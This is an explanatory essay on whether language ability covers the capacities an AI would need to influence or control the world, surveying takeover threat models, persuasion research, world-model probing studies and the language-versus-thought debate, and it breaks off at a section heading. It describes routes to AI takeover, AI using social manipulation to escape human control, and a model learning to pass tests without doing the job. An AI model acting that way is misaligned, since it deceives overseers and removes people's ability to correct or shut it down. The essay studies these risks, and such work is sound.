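# Text generation as a route to AI influence over the world

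## What the claim says and where it came from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. Some writers hold that a system that generates text well already has much of the mental capacity it would need to gain control over events, because people, software and institutions all act on words. In this argument, text generation includes any written output, including computer code and commands to other programs.

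The argument has two parts. The coverage claim is that language ability includes, or can exercise, a large share of the capacities needed for control. The influence claim is that a system can use language ability to influence human decisions and institutions.

The online essay *The Limit of Language Models* makes a cautious form of the coverage claim. It suggests that most of the useful, purely cognitive work people do reaches others through language, so a model can learn it from text. It also cautions that people have a great deal of tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, and that predicting text may not be enough to learn every skill a civilisation has. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes a more confident version of the claim, describing LLM agents (models that work towards a goal over many steps with software tools) as comparable to humans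 in open-ended reasoning, planning and communication. *Artificial Influence* (2023) treats persuasion as central to business and politics, and notes that AI systems may persuade people even when nobody designed them to.

Either half of the claim can be true without the other. A model that reasons and plans as well as any person would have complete coverage but no influence if it ran in a locked room where nobody read its output. The software that picks the next video on a website cannot hold a conversation or plan a holiday, yet it changes what millions of people watch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a system with fairly limited abilities can have large consequences if it is widely used or fills a critical role, and that a model that only produces text can have substantial influence if people or software act on its output.

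### How a model generates text, and how text becomes action

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or a fragment of a word. The network takes the sequence of tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. After "She put the letter in the", it might assign 40% to "envelope", 25% to "post" and tiny amounts to thousands of others (the figures are invented). A program picks one token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds of this. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

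P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. The network predicts the next token in a passage from the training text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's values slightly to make that token a little more probable. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe this task as "next-word prediction over Internet text" and argue that understanding the strengths and limits of LLMs requires taking it into account.

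A network at this stage continues text, which may not answer a question, so developers train it further on examples of requests with good replies. They then train it by reward. The model writes several replies to a request, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs or a sum is right) scores them. Further adjustments make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. This stage matters for the argument because it trains the model to produce whatever earns a high score, rather than what people would have written.

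A tool call is text that other software carries out as a command. The developer describes the available tools in the model's input. One might be a function that sends email, with fields for the address, subject and message. When the model's output contains a command in the agreed format, the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues generating from there. A model that repeats this process to reach a goal is an agent. It still only produces tokens, but those tokens can now make a bank transfer as well as give advice about one.

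Text generation is the core of current systems, but they also handle other kinds of input and output. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) described LLMs as, at their core, text in and text out, but noted that some models already processed images and audio. In a typical design, an extra component converts a picture into sequences of numbers that the network handles alongside its tokens. A system that operates a computer receives pictures of the screen and writes commands to click or type. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list text as one kind of generated output, along with speech, motor movements and computer control actions. They want evaluators to test the whole system with its tools, because testing the model alone would be a poor guide to what people deploy. They admit the awkward result that the intelligence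 credited to a model then depends on the software around it.

### Influence and control

Influence means changing what people or institutions believe, decide or do. A navigation app has influence because drivers usually take the route it suggests, but they can switch it off. Control is influence so great that outcomes depend mainly on the AI system and people cannot reverse it. Parents have similar control over where a two-year-old lives, since the child can object but cannot undo the decision.

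In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) sets a similar standard for the world as a whole: AI systems have taken control when outcomes depend primarily on their behaviour and humans could not shut them down. He illustrates two ways this could happen, without predicting either. In the first, a single system rapidly gains massive capabilities and defeats anyone who tries to stop it. In the second, firms gradually hand LLMs more of the economy, including the computers that run industry, armed forces and infrastructure, until nobody can remove the automation without causing serious failures and suffering.

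In the gradual story, the boundary between influence and control is hard to see because each handover is ordinary influence that managers could have withdrawn at the time, but together the handovers amount to control. Evidence for influence is therefore much easier to collect than evidence for control. An experiment in which people change their minds after talking to a chatbot supports the influence claim, but leaves open whether such effects could add up to something people cannot reverse.

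### What "a large share" means

A share is a fraction, so calculating one requires a list of capacities for the denominator and a rule for how much each one counts. Different lists and rules give very different answers.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, one of which is reading and writing. Language's share rises from 10% to about 40%, before counting memory, if it also includes what else a candidate can show in a typed exam, which is general knowledge, mathematics and much of on-the-spot reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models would score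 differently, but it would still be unclear how much of the total to count as language.

The list is also a choice. It derives from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from statistical analysis of a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard version has 16 broad abilities and that the machine version drops six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues say they leave out bodily skills because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight, so a system that scores zero on that and perfectly on everything else gets 0.5 out of 1. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but their ten are different and include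 attention, planning and self-control, and social cognition, with producing text as one part of one faculty.

GPT-5's overall score also depends on how its ten separate scores are combined. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes an early set of these scores, with a plain average of 58%, and changes only the method of combining them. A plain average lets high scores make up for low ones, but a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, falls sharply when any score is very low. By that method GPT-5 gets 16%. Fourati's own measure averages over a range of rules from lenient to strict and gives 24%. Because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends partly on how tiny that number is.

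Which rule suits the question of control depends on whether a system can work around its gaps. A system with no lasting memory might manage by keeping notes in a file, or it might fail at its first long project. Psychometric theory does not settle the choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the weighting of domains and the rule for combining them "remain discretionary". All these lists also measure likeness to human cognition rather than the ability to take control. Baum says there is no definitive list of the capabilities needed to take control, and he works from six that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed.

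### From the teleprinter to ChatGPT

The idea that typed words give access to most of a mind goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages, ideally by teleprinter, with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing chose typing to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities". He thought that question and answer suited almost any field of human endeavour, and his sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He also recognised that the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations, so players can boast of their strength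 or heroism without having to prove it.

The coverage claim descends from Turing's imitation game, which also contains a trace of the influence claim because the machine succeeds by giving a person a false belief through text alone. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. However, the interrogator's verdict has no consequences outside the game, such as a signed order or a transfer of money.

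Baum mentions later work, from 2012 onwards, on "oracle" AI, imagined systems that only answer questions, and on whether even those could take over. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made social manipulation one of several routes to power. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* says an AI could use it to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action the AI wants. Bostrom counted such a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The guide also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argues that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power, even though much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. Davis suggests that a supercomputer may be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. If he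 is right, the influence claim would still need its own argument even if the coverage claim were entirely true.

Language models that could write fluently appeared soon afterwards. *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements* (2019) described an experiment that used a language model to write diplomatic speeches. It noted that OpenAI had held back an advanced text generator for fear of misuse, and expected others to reproduce the technology within months. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 followed in 2020. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered how AI built for persuasion might affect public reasoning. He expected progress to be slow, defences to improve and public reasoning to deteriorate somewhat, but not massively. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) reported that single models could write short summaries, translate,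 draw basic analogies and hold basic conversations. It raised the possibility that simply making models larger might enable them to persuade people over a long dialogue, whether or not their makers intended it.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 turned this into a public argument. Baum calls it arguably the first time that actual AI systems had caused concern about takeover. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute listed "loss of control of our civilization" among the dangers and called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that command of language gives AI a hold on institutions, while critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru replied that talk of takeover distracts from harms LLMs already cause. Gilson (2023) put the popular version of the question in the headline of *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, asking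 whether the machines think or are just very good at convincing us that they do. The second possibility does little to dismiss the influence claim, because that claim is about the ability to convince people.

Baum compared GPT-4 and its contemporaries with the capacities for takeover and reached a sceptical conclusion. The models showed promise in social manipulation and economic work but did badly at strategy, which he thought was arguably the most important capacity. He still granted that "a lot can be accomplished through language", through communication and code. His assessment of strategy is based on models from 2023 and early 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2026 description of agents as comparable to humans in planning.

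The dispute about influence has been less technical. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a short online post, recounts the view of the author's friend that society adapts to new tricks and pushes back. It responds by pointing to powerful men in history and arguing that an AI could do what they did. A commenter objects that persuasion depends on who is speaking, and that words which work for a large, frightening man may fail for a child or an AI. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that prisoners generally cannot talk their way out of prison.

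Four views have come out of these arguments:

- Language covers most of the capacities that matter, because people do or record most of their thinking in words and a model can learn it from there.
- Language is a small part of thinking, and fluent text can hide the absence of the rest.
- Command of language gives power, because laws, money, orders and shared beliefs all work through words.
- People are hard to move with words, because they distrust strangers, hold on to their opinions and learn to resist new methods of persuasion.

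## The case that language covers most of the capacities that matter

Two arguments support the claim that language covers most of the capacities that matter. The prediction argument is that a network trained on text can only predict it well by modeling whatever produced it, and much of that was people reasoning, planning and describing the world. The interface argument is that code, contracts, orders, plans and tool calls are all text, so a system that writes well can operate many instruments with one skill.

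### What good prediction requires

Training scores each prediction by its log loss, which depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ P(actual next token)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A network that gave the right word a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits on that word, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a network that almost rules out the right word has a very large loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over a huge amount of text.

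Many improvements in prediction are easy, because spelling, grammar and stock phrases are enough to predict much of an ordinary sentence. But suppose a new detective story has ten suspects and its last line is "The murderer was", followed by a name. A network that has learned only the cast list gives each suspect a probability of 0.1. Grammar doesn't help, because all ten names are grammatical. To give the right name a probability of 0.9, which cuts the prediction loss on that name by 3.2 bits, the network has to follow the plot and connect the muddy boots in chapter three with the false alibi in chapter nine, or do an equivalent calculation.

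Supporters argue that a network can predict text better if it models the things the text describes. For example, "dogs are mammals" is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Training text also includes server logs, tables of measurements and reports of experiments, which a network would predict better if it had some model of the servers or the chemicals. Someone can copy out the results of an experiment without understanding them, but predicting the results before reading them takes some grasp of the chemistry. A network could therefore become more capable than the most capable writer in its training text. Supporters conclude that a network that kept reducing its loss would eventually need general intelligence well beyond the human level.

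That claim depends heavily on the word "eventually". Apart from the problem of unwritten knowledge, supporters concede that the written record may fit more than one possible world, so even a perfect predictor of our texts could be wrong about things nobody has described. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the loss of real networks as falling steadily, in an almost law-like way, with increases in network size, training text and computation. Developers can therefore lower the loss fairly reliably, but they cannot tell from the trend which abilities will result.

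Predicting one token at a time can still produce an understanding of plots, because a network reuses its calculations on earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. During training, an error at the end of a passage therefore also adjusts how the network processes the beginning. For example, a network can learn to keep track of muddy boots mentioned in chapter three because they help it predict text much later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses this mechanism to explain why networks develop internal features that don't help predict the very next word.

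On a more modest version of the prediction argument, a language model imitates humanity's collective intelligence. It learns less efficiently than a person, needing far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But that text gives it the results of other people's thinking in medicine, law, engineering and other fields, without having to repeat the work. This would explain why LLMs can provide so much information about so many subjects. However, imitation alone gives no reason to expect a model to go far beyond the best human writers. The network also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is enough to recall a fact or apply a rule of thumb but not to multiply two 200-digit numbers in a single step. Writing out the intermediate steps partly overcomes this limit, because each step becomes part of the input for the next.

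Rothschild's *Language and Thought* (2024) gives a reason why text in particular should have this effect. He notes that the only AI systems to reason across many subjects, combining physics with people's motives, for instance, were those trained extensively on language. Systems that learned to play games or recognise faces stayed narrow. He attributes this to language leaving out irrelevant detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while 15 seconds of low-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million. He argues that having so much less to predict makes general inference manageable for a computer. He says a system without any language training would prove him wrong if, for example, it continued videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims.

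His evidence also fits another explanation. People write down their inferences, so a network trained on text sees millions of worked examples of reasoning, whereas video mostly shows what happened. Whether the advantage comes from these examples or from text being compact, it supports the claim that language covers most of the capacities that matter. But if it comes from the examples, a model depends more on what people have written down.

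### Worlds learned from game records

Researchers have a hard time checking whether a network has followed the plot of a novel, because nobody knows what following a plot looks like inside a network. Board games are easier to check, since the rules are exact and researchers know the true position after every move.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data contained only lists of squares, with no board or rules. In games outside that data, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorised games, the team chose one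 of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

The team then looked for the board inside the network using probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing its input). At the best layer, a probe was wrong about the contents of a square only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, and the network switched to predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. This is the study's most important result because it suggests that the network was using its record of the board to choose moves.

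These probes were fairly complex, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe might compute the board itself from a list of moves. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), made that much less likely. Li and colleagues had tried linear probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, but these were wrong more than 20% of the time when classifying each square as black or white. The follow-up found that linear probes worked well when they instead classified each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

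An LLM has to handle many subjects whose rules conflict. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested a small version of that problem by training single networks on two games at once, for example ordinary Othello and a variant that removes trapped discs from the board. The networks used one shared representation of the board, and edits designed with a probe from one game worked almost as well on the other. In another test, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. Compared directly, the network's two sets of board features had a similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one set to line up with the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random features put through the same procedure. The network had apparently learned the structure of the game separately from the names of its squares.

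All this supports the prediction argument in the sense that predicting sequences can produce a usable model of what generated them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) extends this to language only tentatively, saying that systems that predict sufficiently varied data "may implicitly learn" models of actions and their effects.

### Accurate predictions from a faulty map

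A network can predict almost perfectly with a poor model of the world, or with none. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random and remembers nothing makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

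They found something similar in a more realistic case, when they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers tested what map the networks had learned, the networks often failed to treat two routes to the same junction as leading to the same place, or to tell different junctions apart. A map reconstructed from their outputs had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist, and performance broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

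*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in physics. The researchers trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's law of gravity, but its outputs implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for different parts of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that even 20 billion tokens of orbit data had not fixed the problem, so more of the same data probably won't fix it.

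In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) deliberately looked for failures, whereas the Manhattan detours created difficulty by accident. They trained 24 networks on chess games, and those with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Then they built an opponent that always played legally but chose whichever move made an illegal reply most likely. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39% of games that began from familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. That network seems to have learned the usual patterns of human games better than it learned the rules.

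Balogh and Jelasity also tried to teach the rules more directly. They trained some networks to spread their predictions over every legal move, and others to output the position of the pieces as they went along. None of the 24 networks became fully reliable. Researchers could use probes to read the board from the networks' activations, but in most cases what the probes found had little to do with the moves the networks chose. This conflicts with earlier chess research, summarised in *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), in which editing the internal board changed the moves predictably. The difference may come from the networks or from the methods, so finding a readable board in a network is weak evidence until an edit shows that the network uses it.

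Even Othello-GPT is a little less accurate than the original study suggested. That study counted only the network's top choice of move, whereas *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability it gave to illegal moves. That probability stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by the 58th move. This matters because programs that generate text often sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the top choice. Cao and colleagues conclude that the network largely follows the rules, but they caution that a network can have near-perfect scores for legal moves and a readable board while relying on memorised statistics. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test, in which a network must give the complete position after every move in 10 million games.

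These networks are far smaller than commercial LLMs, and each learned from one kind of sequence. A larger network with more varied training might build better models of the world, or it might just memorise more shortcuts. Still, the experiments are evidence against the simplest form of the prediction argument. To predict well, a network must capture something about the source of its training text, but only as much as helps it predict that text.

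Gaps can survive because log loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose the detective story is 100,000 tokens long. Solving the murder lowers the total loss by 3.2 bits, or 0.00003 bits per token. Getting slightly better at commas and common phrases, by an average of 0.001 bits per token, lowers it by 100 bits, about thirty times as much. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still fail completely on the one word that matters. Plans contain many such words, so even rare errors add up. If its errors are independent, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

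### Text as the universal interface

The interface argument is that an agent can operate many different instruments by writing. A surgeon, a pilot and a crane driver each need a separate physical skill, but someone who runs a business from a laptop operates all their instruments by writing. An agent could answer a customer's email, draft the contract, query a database for the stock level, issue a payment command and send instructions to a courier, who then does the physical work. The influence claim covers whether the customer honours the contract and whether the courier obeys.

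The pseudonymous writer roon made this argument in "Text is the Universal Interface", an essay published shortly before the release of ChatGPT. roon drew a comparison with Unix, an operating system whose small programs pass text to one another, so people can combine them in ways their programmers never planned. roon thought that people who understood LLMs would start to ask how any business process or engineering problem could become a stream of text.

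Recto (2025), in *Text is Not the Universal Interface*, replies that roon uses "text" in two senses. The first is a data format, a sequence of characters that people can read and programs can process, and Recto agrees that text in this sense is an excellent interface. The second is ordinary language, in which people can describe a problem imprecisely. LLMs accept such descriptions, unlike Unix tools. Recto objects that because an LLM will accept a description of almost any problem, people come to expect it to solve almost any problem.

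Being able to state a task in text does not mean that text can solve it. "Write a peace treaty that both sides will keep" is a clear request, and a fluent model will produce a treaty, but that does not mean both sides will keep it. Recto borrows a phrase from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1984 that vague programming tools give their users "an illusion of power". The illusion is worse with LLMs because a wrong answer can look like a right one, so users may not know when the model has failed.

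Some of Recto's examples are about the coding tools of early 2025, which made up functions that did not exist and could not take in large projects. Newer tools are better, but his distinction does not depend on those faults. The interface argument shows that a system that produces text can send commands to many instruments. The claim that the system knows which commands to send needs support from the prediction argument or some other source. Recto does make two substantial concessions for anyone worried about influence. He accepts that messages, emails and internal documents hold much of an organisation's memory, and that ordinary language makes LLMs much easier to connect to the world outside the computer.

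One attempt to measure the reach of text uses research on working from home. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of jobs in the United States entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. They used surveys about the conditions and activities of each occupation to exclude those that depended on, for example, working outdoors or operating machinery. The argument is that if a person can do a job through a computer, an AI system could in principle do it the same way.

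This is only a rough proxy for coverage. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which work could continue during the pandemic, so their method measures whether a job requires someone's physical presence, not how much of it is language. A home worker may spend the day on video calls, judging whether a client is nervous, or editing photographs. The estimate also misses text in jobs that people can't do from home. A nurse has to be on the ward, but writes notes that determine what the next shift does. Finally, a count of jobs gives every job the same weight, though control would depend far more on a few of them than on most. A general may have to be at headquarters, but still moves an army mainly by giving orders.

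### Training on results

The best reply to both objections is that developers no longer rely on prediction alone. They also train models with rewards, and where a computer can check the answer, they can reward whatever works.

In the detective story, the murderer's name is only one of 100,000 tokens that count toward log loss. If training instead gives the model one point for naming the murderer and nothing otherwise, the entire score depends on that name. This scoring addresses the complaint that average loss hides failure on rare, decisive steps. It also answers part of Recto's objection, because fluent nonsense scores zero.

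In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for R1-Zero, a model that had first learned to predict text. DeepSeek then trained it further by rewarding correct answers to problems, mainly in mathematics and coding, that a program could check. The model had no worked solutions from people to imitate during this reward training. On the 2024 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, the share it got right in a single attempt rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers also became much longer as training continued, because it wrote out more steps and went back to check them. The gain is evidence that the model had gained abilities from learning to predict text that it was not using well, and that reward could bring them out.

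Developers can also train LLMs on records of actions and what followed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026), which is cautious about what models learn from prediction, reports that this training makes LLMs better at predicting the consequences of actions. In 2026 agents have also completed much longer software tasks and harder cyber tests than they could a year earlier, which would be surprising if imitating human text still limited them.

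Reward training works best where checks are quick, need few resources and are hard to fool. A program can run a thousand tests in a few seconds, and a sum is either right or wrong. This favours mathematics and software. Software matters a great deal to the claim that language covers most of the important capacities, because it is where text acts on the world most directly. Even in software, though, a model may learn to pass the tests without doing the job, because it is rewarded for passing.

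Most of what people do with power is harder to check. Developers can ask human raters or another model to score a business strategy or a diplomatic plan, but training then favours plans that sound good to the rater. Real outcomes take a long time to arrive, and they also depend on luck and other people's decisions. A plan for winning an election gets one result after a year or two, and nobody can rerun the election ten thousand times to improve the plan.

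## The case that language is a small part of thinking

Critics of the coverage claim argue that language and thinking are different abilities, so a machine could write fluently and still lack most of what people use to understand the world and act on it. They draw on brain research, how children learn, and the philosophy of meaning.

### Thinking without words

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* contrasts two views of the role of language in the human mind. One is that people think at least partly in language, and that some thoughts may be impossible without it. The other is that people have thoughts first and use language as a code to communicate them.

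The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson defended the second idea in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). They argue that people can lose language and still think, and that some kinds of hard thinking don't activate the brain's language areas. Neither would be true if people thought in language.

Their first kind of evidence comes from aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. In the most severe form, global aphasia, people can hardly speak or follow a sentence. Fedorenko and her co-authors cite patients with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believed. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on how to judge whether LLMs understand anything, also mentions patients who could compose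 music.

Their second kind of evidence comes from brain scans. A volunteer reads sentences and then lists of made-up words while a scanner tracks blood flow. The areas that respond more to the sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, are that person's language network. Researchers then observe the same areas during other tasks. According to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, the network responds to written, spoken and signed language but not to mental arithmetic, music, gestures or computer programming. People seem to use largely different parts of the brain for prose and code, whereas an LLM writes both with the same neural network.

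In another experiment from the same paper, volunteers looked at drawings of one person doing something to another and judged whether the event was plausible. Their language networks responded to the drawings, though less than to sentences. But two people with global aphasia, who were very bad at matching sentences to pictures, judged the drawings nearly as well as healthy people of their age. Activity in the language network during a task therefore doesn't prove that the task depends on the network.

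Results from larger groups of patients are less favourable to this case. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports on a card-sorting test in which people have to work out an unstated rule. About 70% of the patients found at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe language impairment did. Patients whose main difficulty was with grammar often did well, so the paper treats grammar and reasoning as independent, but it questions whether reasoning is also independent of understanding words.

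A large stroke can damage neighbouring areas, so two abilities may disappear together even if neither depends on the other. A patient who has lost one ability and kept the other is therefore more informative than a correlation between the two losses. Magnetic stimulation also helps, because it briefly suppresses one small area of a healthy brain. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* reports that when part of Broca's area, which is important for grammar, was suppressed this way, volunteers got worse at problems about the grammar of sentences but not at logical deduction.

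Fedorenko and her co-authors add that good language does not guarantee good thinking, since some people with genetic or psychiatric disorders speak well but have serious trouble reasoning. They also point out that languages have the features of an efficient code for communication; for example, common words tend to be short. Rothschild, however, suggests that language may have evolved partly for its usefulness in thought, because compact descriptions also make inference easier. He leaves open how far this is true of people.

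### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues used this research to evaluate LLMs. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing to write "the keys to the cabinet are here" and not "is here". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. "I put the ice cream in the oven to keep it cold" is grammatical, but it shows poor functional competence because ovens heat food.

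"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" warns against assuming that a fluent speaker must be a good thinker, and against concluding from a model's bad reasoning that it has not mastered language. It reports that the LLMs of the time were surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional tasks, which often required specialised further training or separate software modules.

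This distinction makes the coverage claim ambiguous. The claim is true almost by definition if "language ability" includes functional competence, which covers most of what people do with their minds, but plainly false if it means only formal competence. The disagreement is about whether the training that gives a model formal competence also gives it functional competence.

Brain research cannot settle whether a machine can learn to think from text. People used their reasoning and social understanding, as well as their language networks, to write the text that LLMs learn from. An LLM could therefore learn about all of these abilities, just as someone who read all of a company's files would learn about both its accounting and its engineering, even if the two departments worked in separate buildings. Evidence that language is separate from these other abilities in the brain shows that a machine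 could have one without the others, but it gives no reason to think that a machine cannot learn them all from text.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes even the conclusion about people. Two abilities that use different brain mechanisms in adults may not have developed separately in childhood. Most people with aphasia had decades of language before their strokes, so their preserved reasoning shows that adults can reason without language, but not that they could have learned to reason without it.

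Researchers have looked for the same separation inside LLMs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the parts of five models that were responsible for ten tasks. Formal and functional tasks mostly used different parts, but so did different formal tasks. The models therefore had no single language module like the one in the human brain, although formal tasks showed some signs of shared mechanisms.

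According to Rothschild, a system with only formal competence would answer the question of why American states have different birds as mascots by saying that birds build nests in many states. LLMs were already much better than that in 2024, so they had acquired at least some functional competence. But Mahowald and colleagues were right that prediction alone might not be enough. Developers have since relied heavily on reward training and on tools such as calculators and search engines. These methods fit the description of specialised training and extra modules quite well.

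### What a child sees

Another group of critics thinks the problem is language itself. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that a system trained only on words will always have a shallow understanding. Their reason is that words carry little information without the shared background that readers bring to them. They cite research finding that children's comprehension of a passage depended more on their knowledge of its subject than on their reading skill. They think most of this shared background is know-how that people and animals get from perceiving and acting.

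LeCun still held this view in April 2026, when he told an audience that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

He has also put numbers on the argument. In a widely shared post from March 2024, he assumed that developers train a typical LLM on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read. He compared this with what a four-year-old has seen in 16,000 waking hours, through two optic nerves with a million fibres each, at ten bytes per second per fibre:

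text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received more than 50 times as much data as the LLM. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from the senses and that AI will not reach human level without learning from something like vision.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. In later lectures LeCun used one byte per second per fibre, which divides the child's total by ten, and a larger training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens at three bytes each. Both totals then come to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

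A more basic problem is that bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much anyone can learn from it. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, as Rothschild notes, so by LeCun's original figures a child staring at a blank wall takes in more than six copies of the novel every second. LeCun anticipated this objection. He agreed that vision is highly redundant, but argued that a learning system needs this redundancy because it can discover the structure of the world by predicting one part of the signal from another.

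That reply works well for physical knowledge. A child can learn from millions of similar images that objects persist when hidden and fall when dropped, which people rarely write down. But a child learns very little from them about contract law or the causes of inflation, which are mostly learned through words. People born blind are also evidence against using the optic nerve as a measure of knowledge. They receive none of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes and still learn to speak, reason and run organisations, although they do have touch, hearing and movement.

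Part of the argument also no longer applies to leading models. Browning and LeCun were writing about systems trained only on text, but developers now train leading models on images as well. If training on images helps those models understand the physical world better, that would support LeCun's view of where knowledge comes from, but not his pessimism about systems built around an LLM.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

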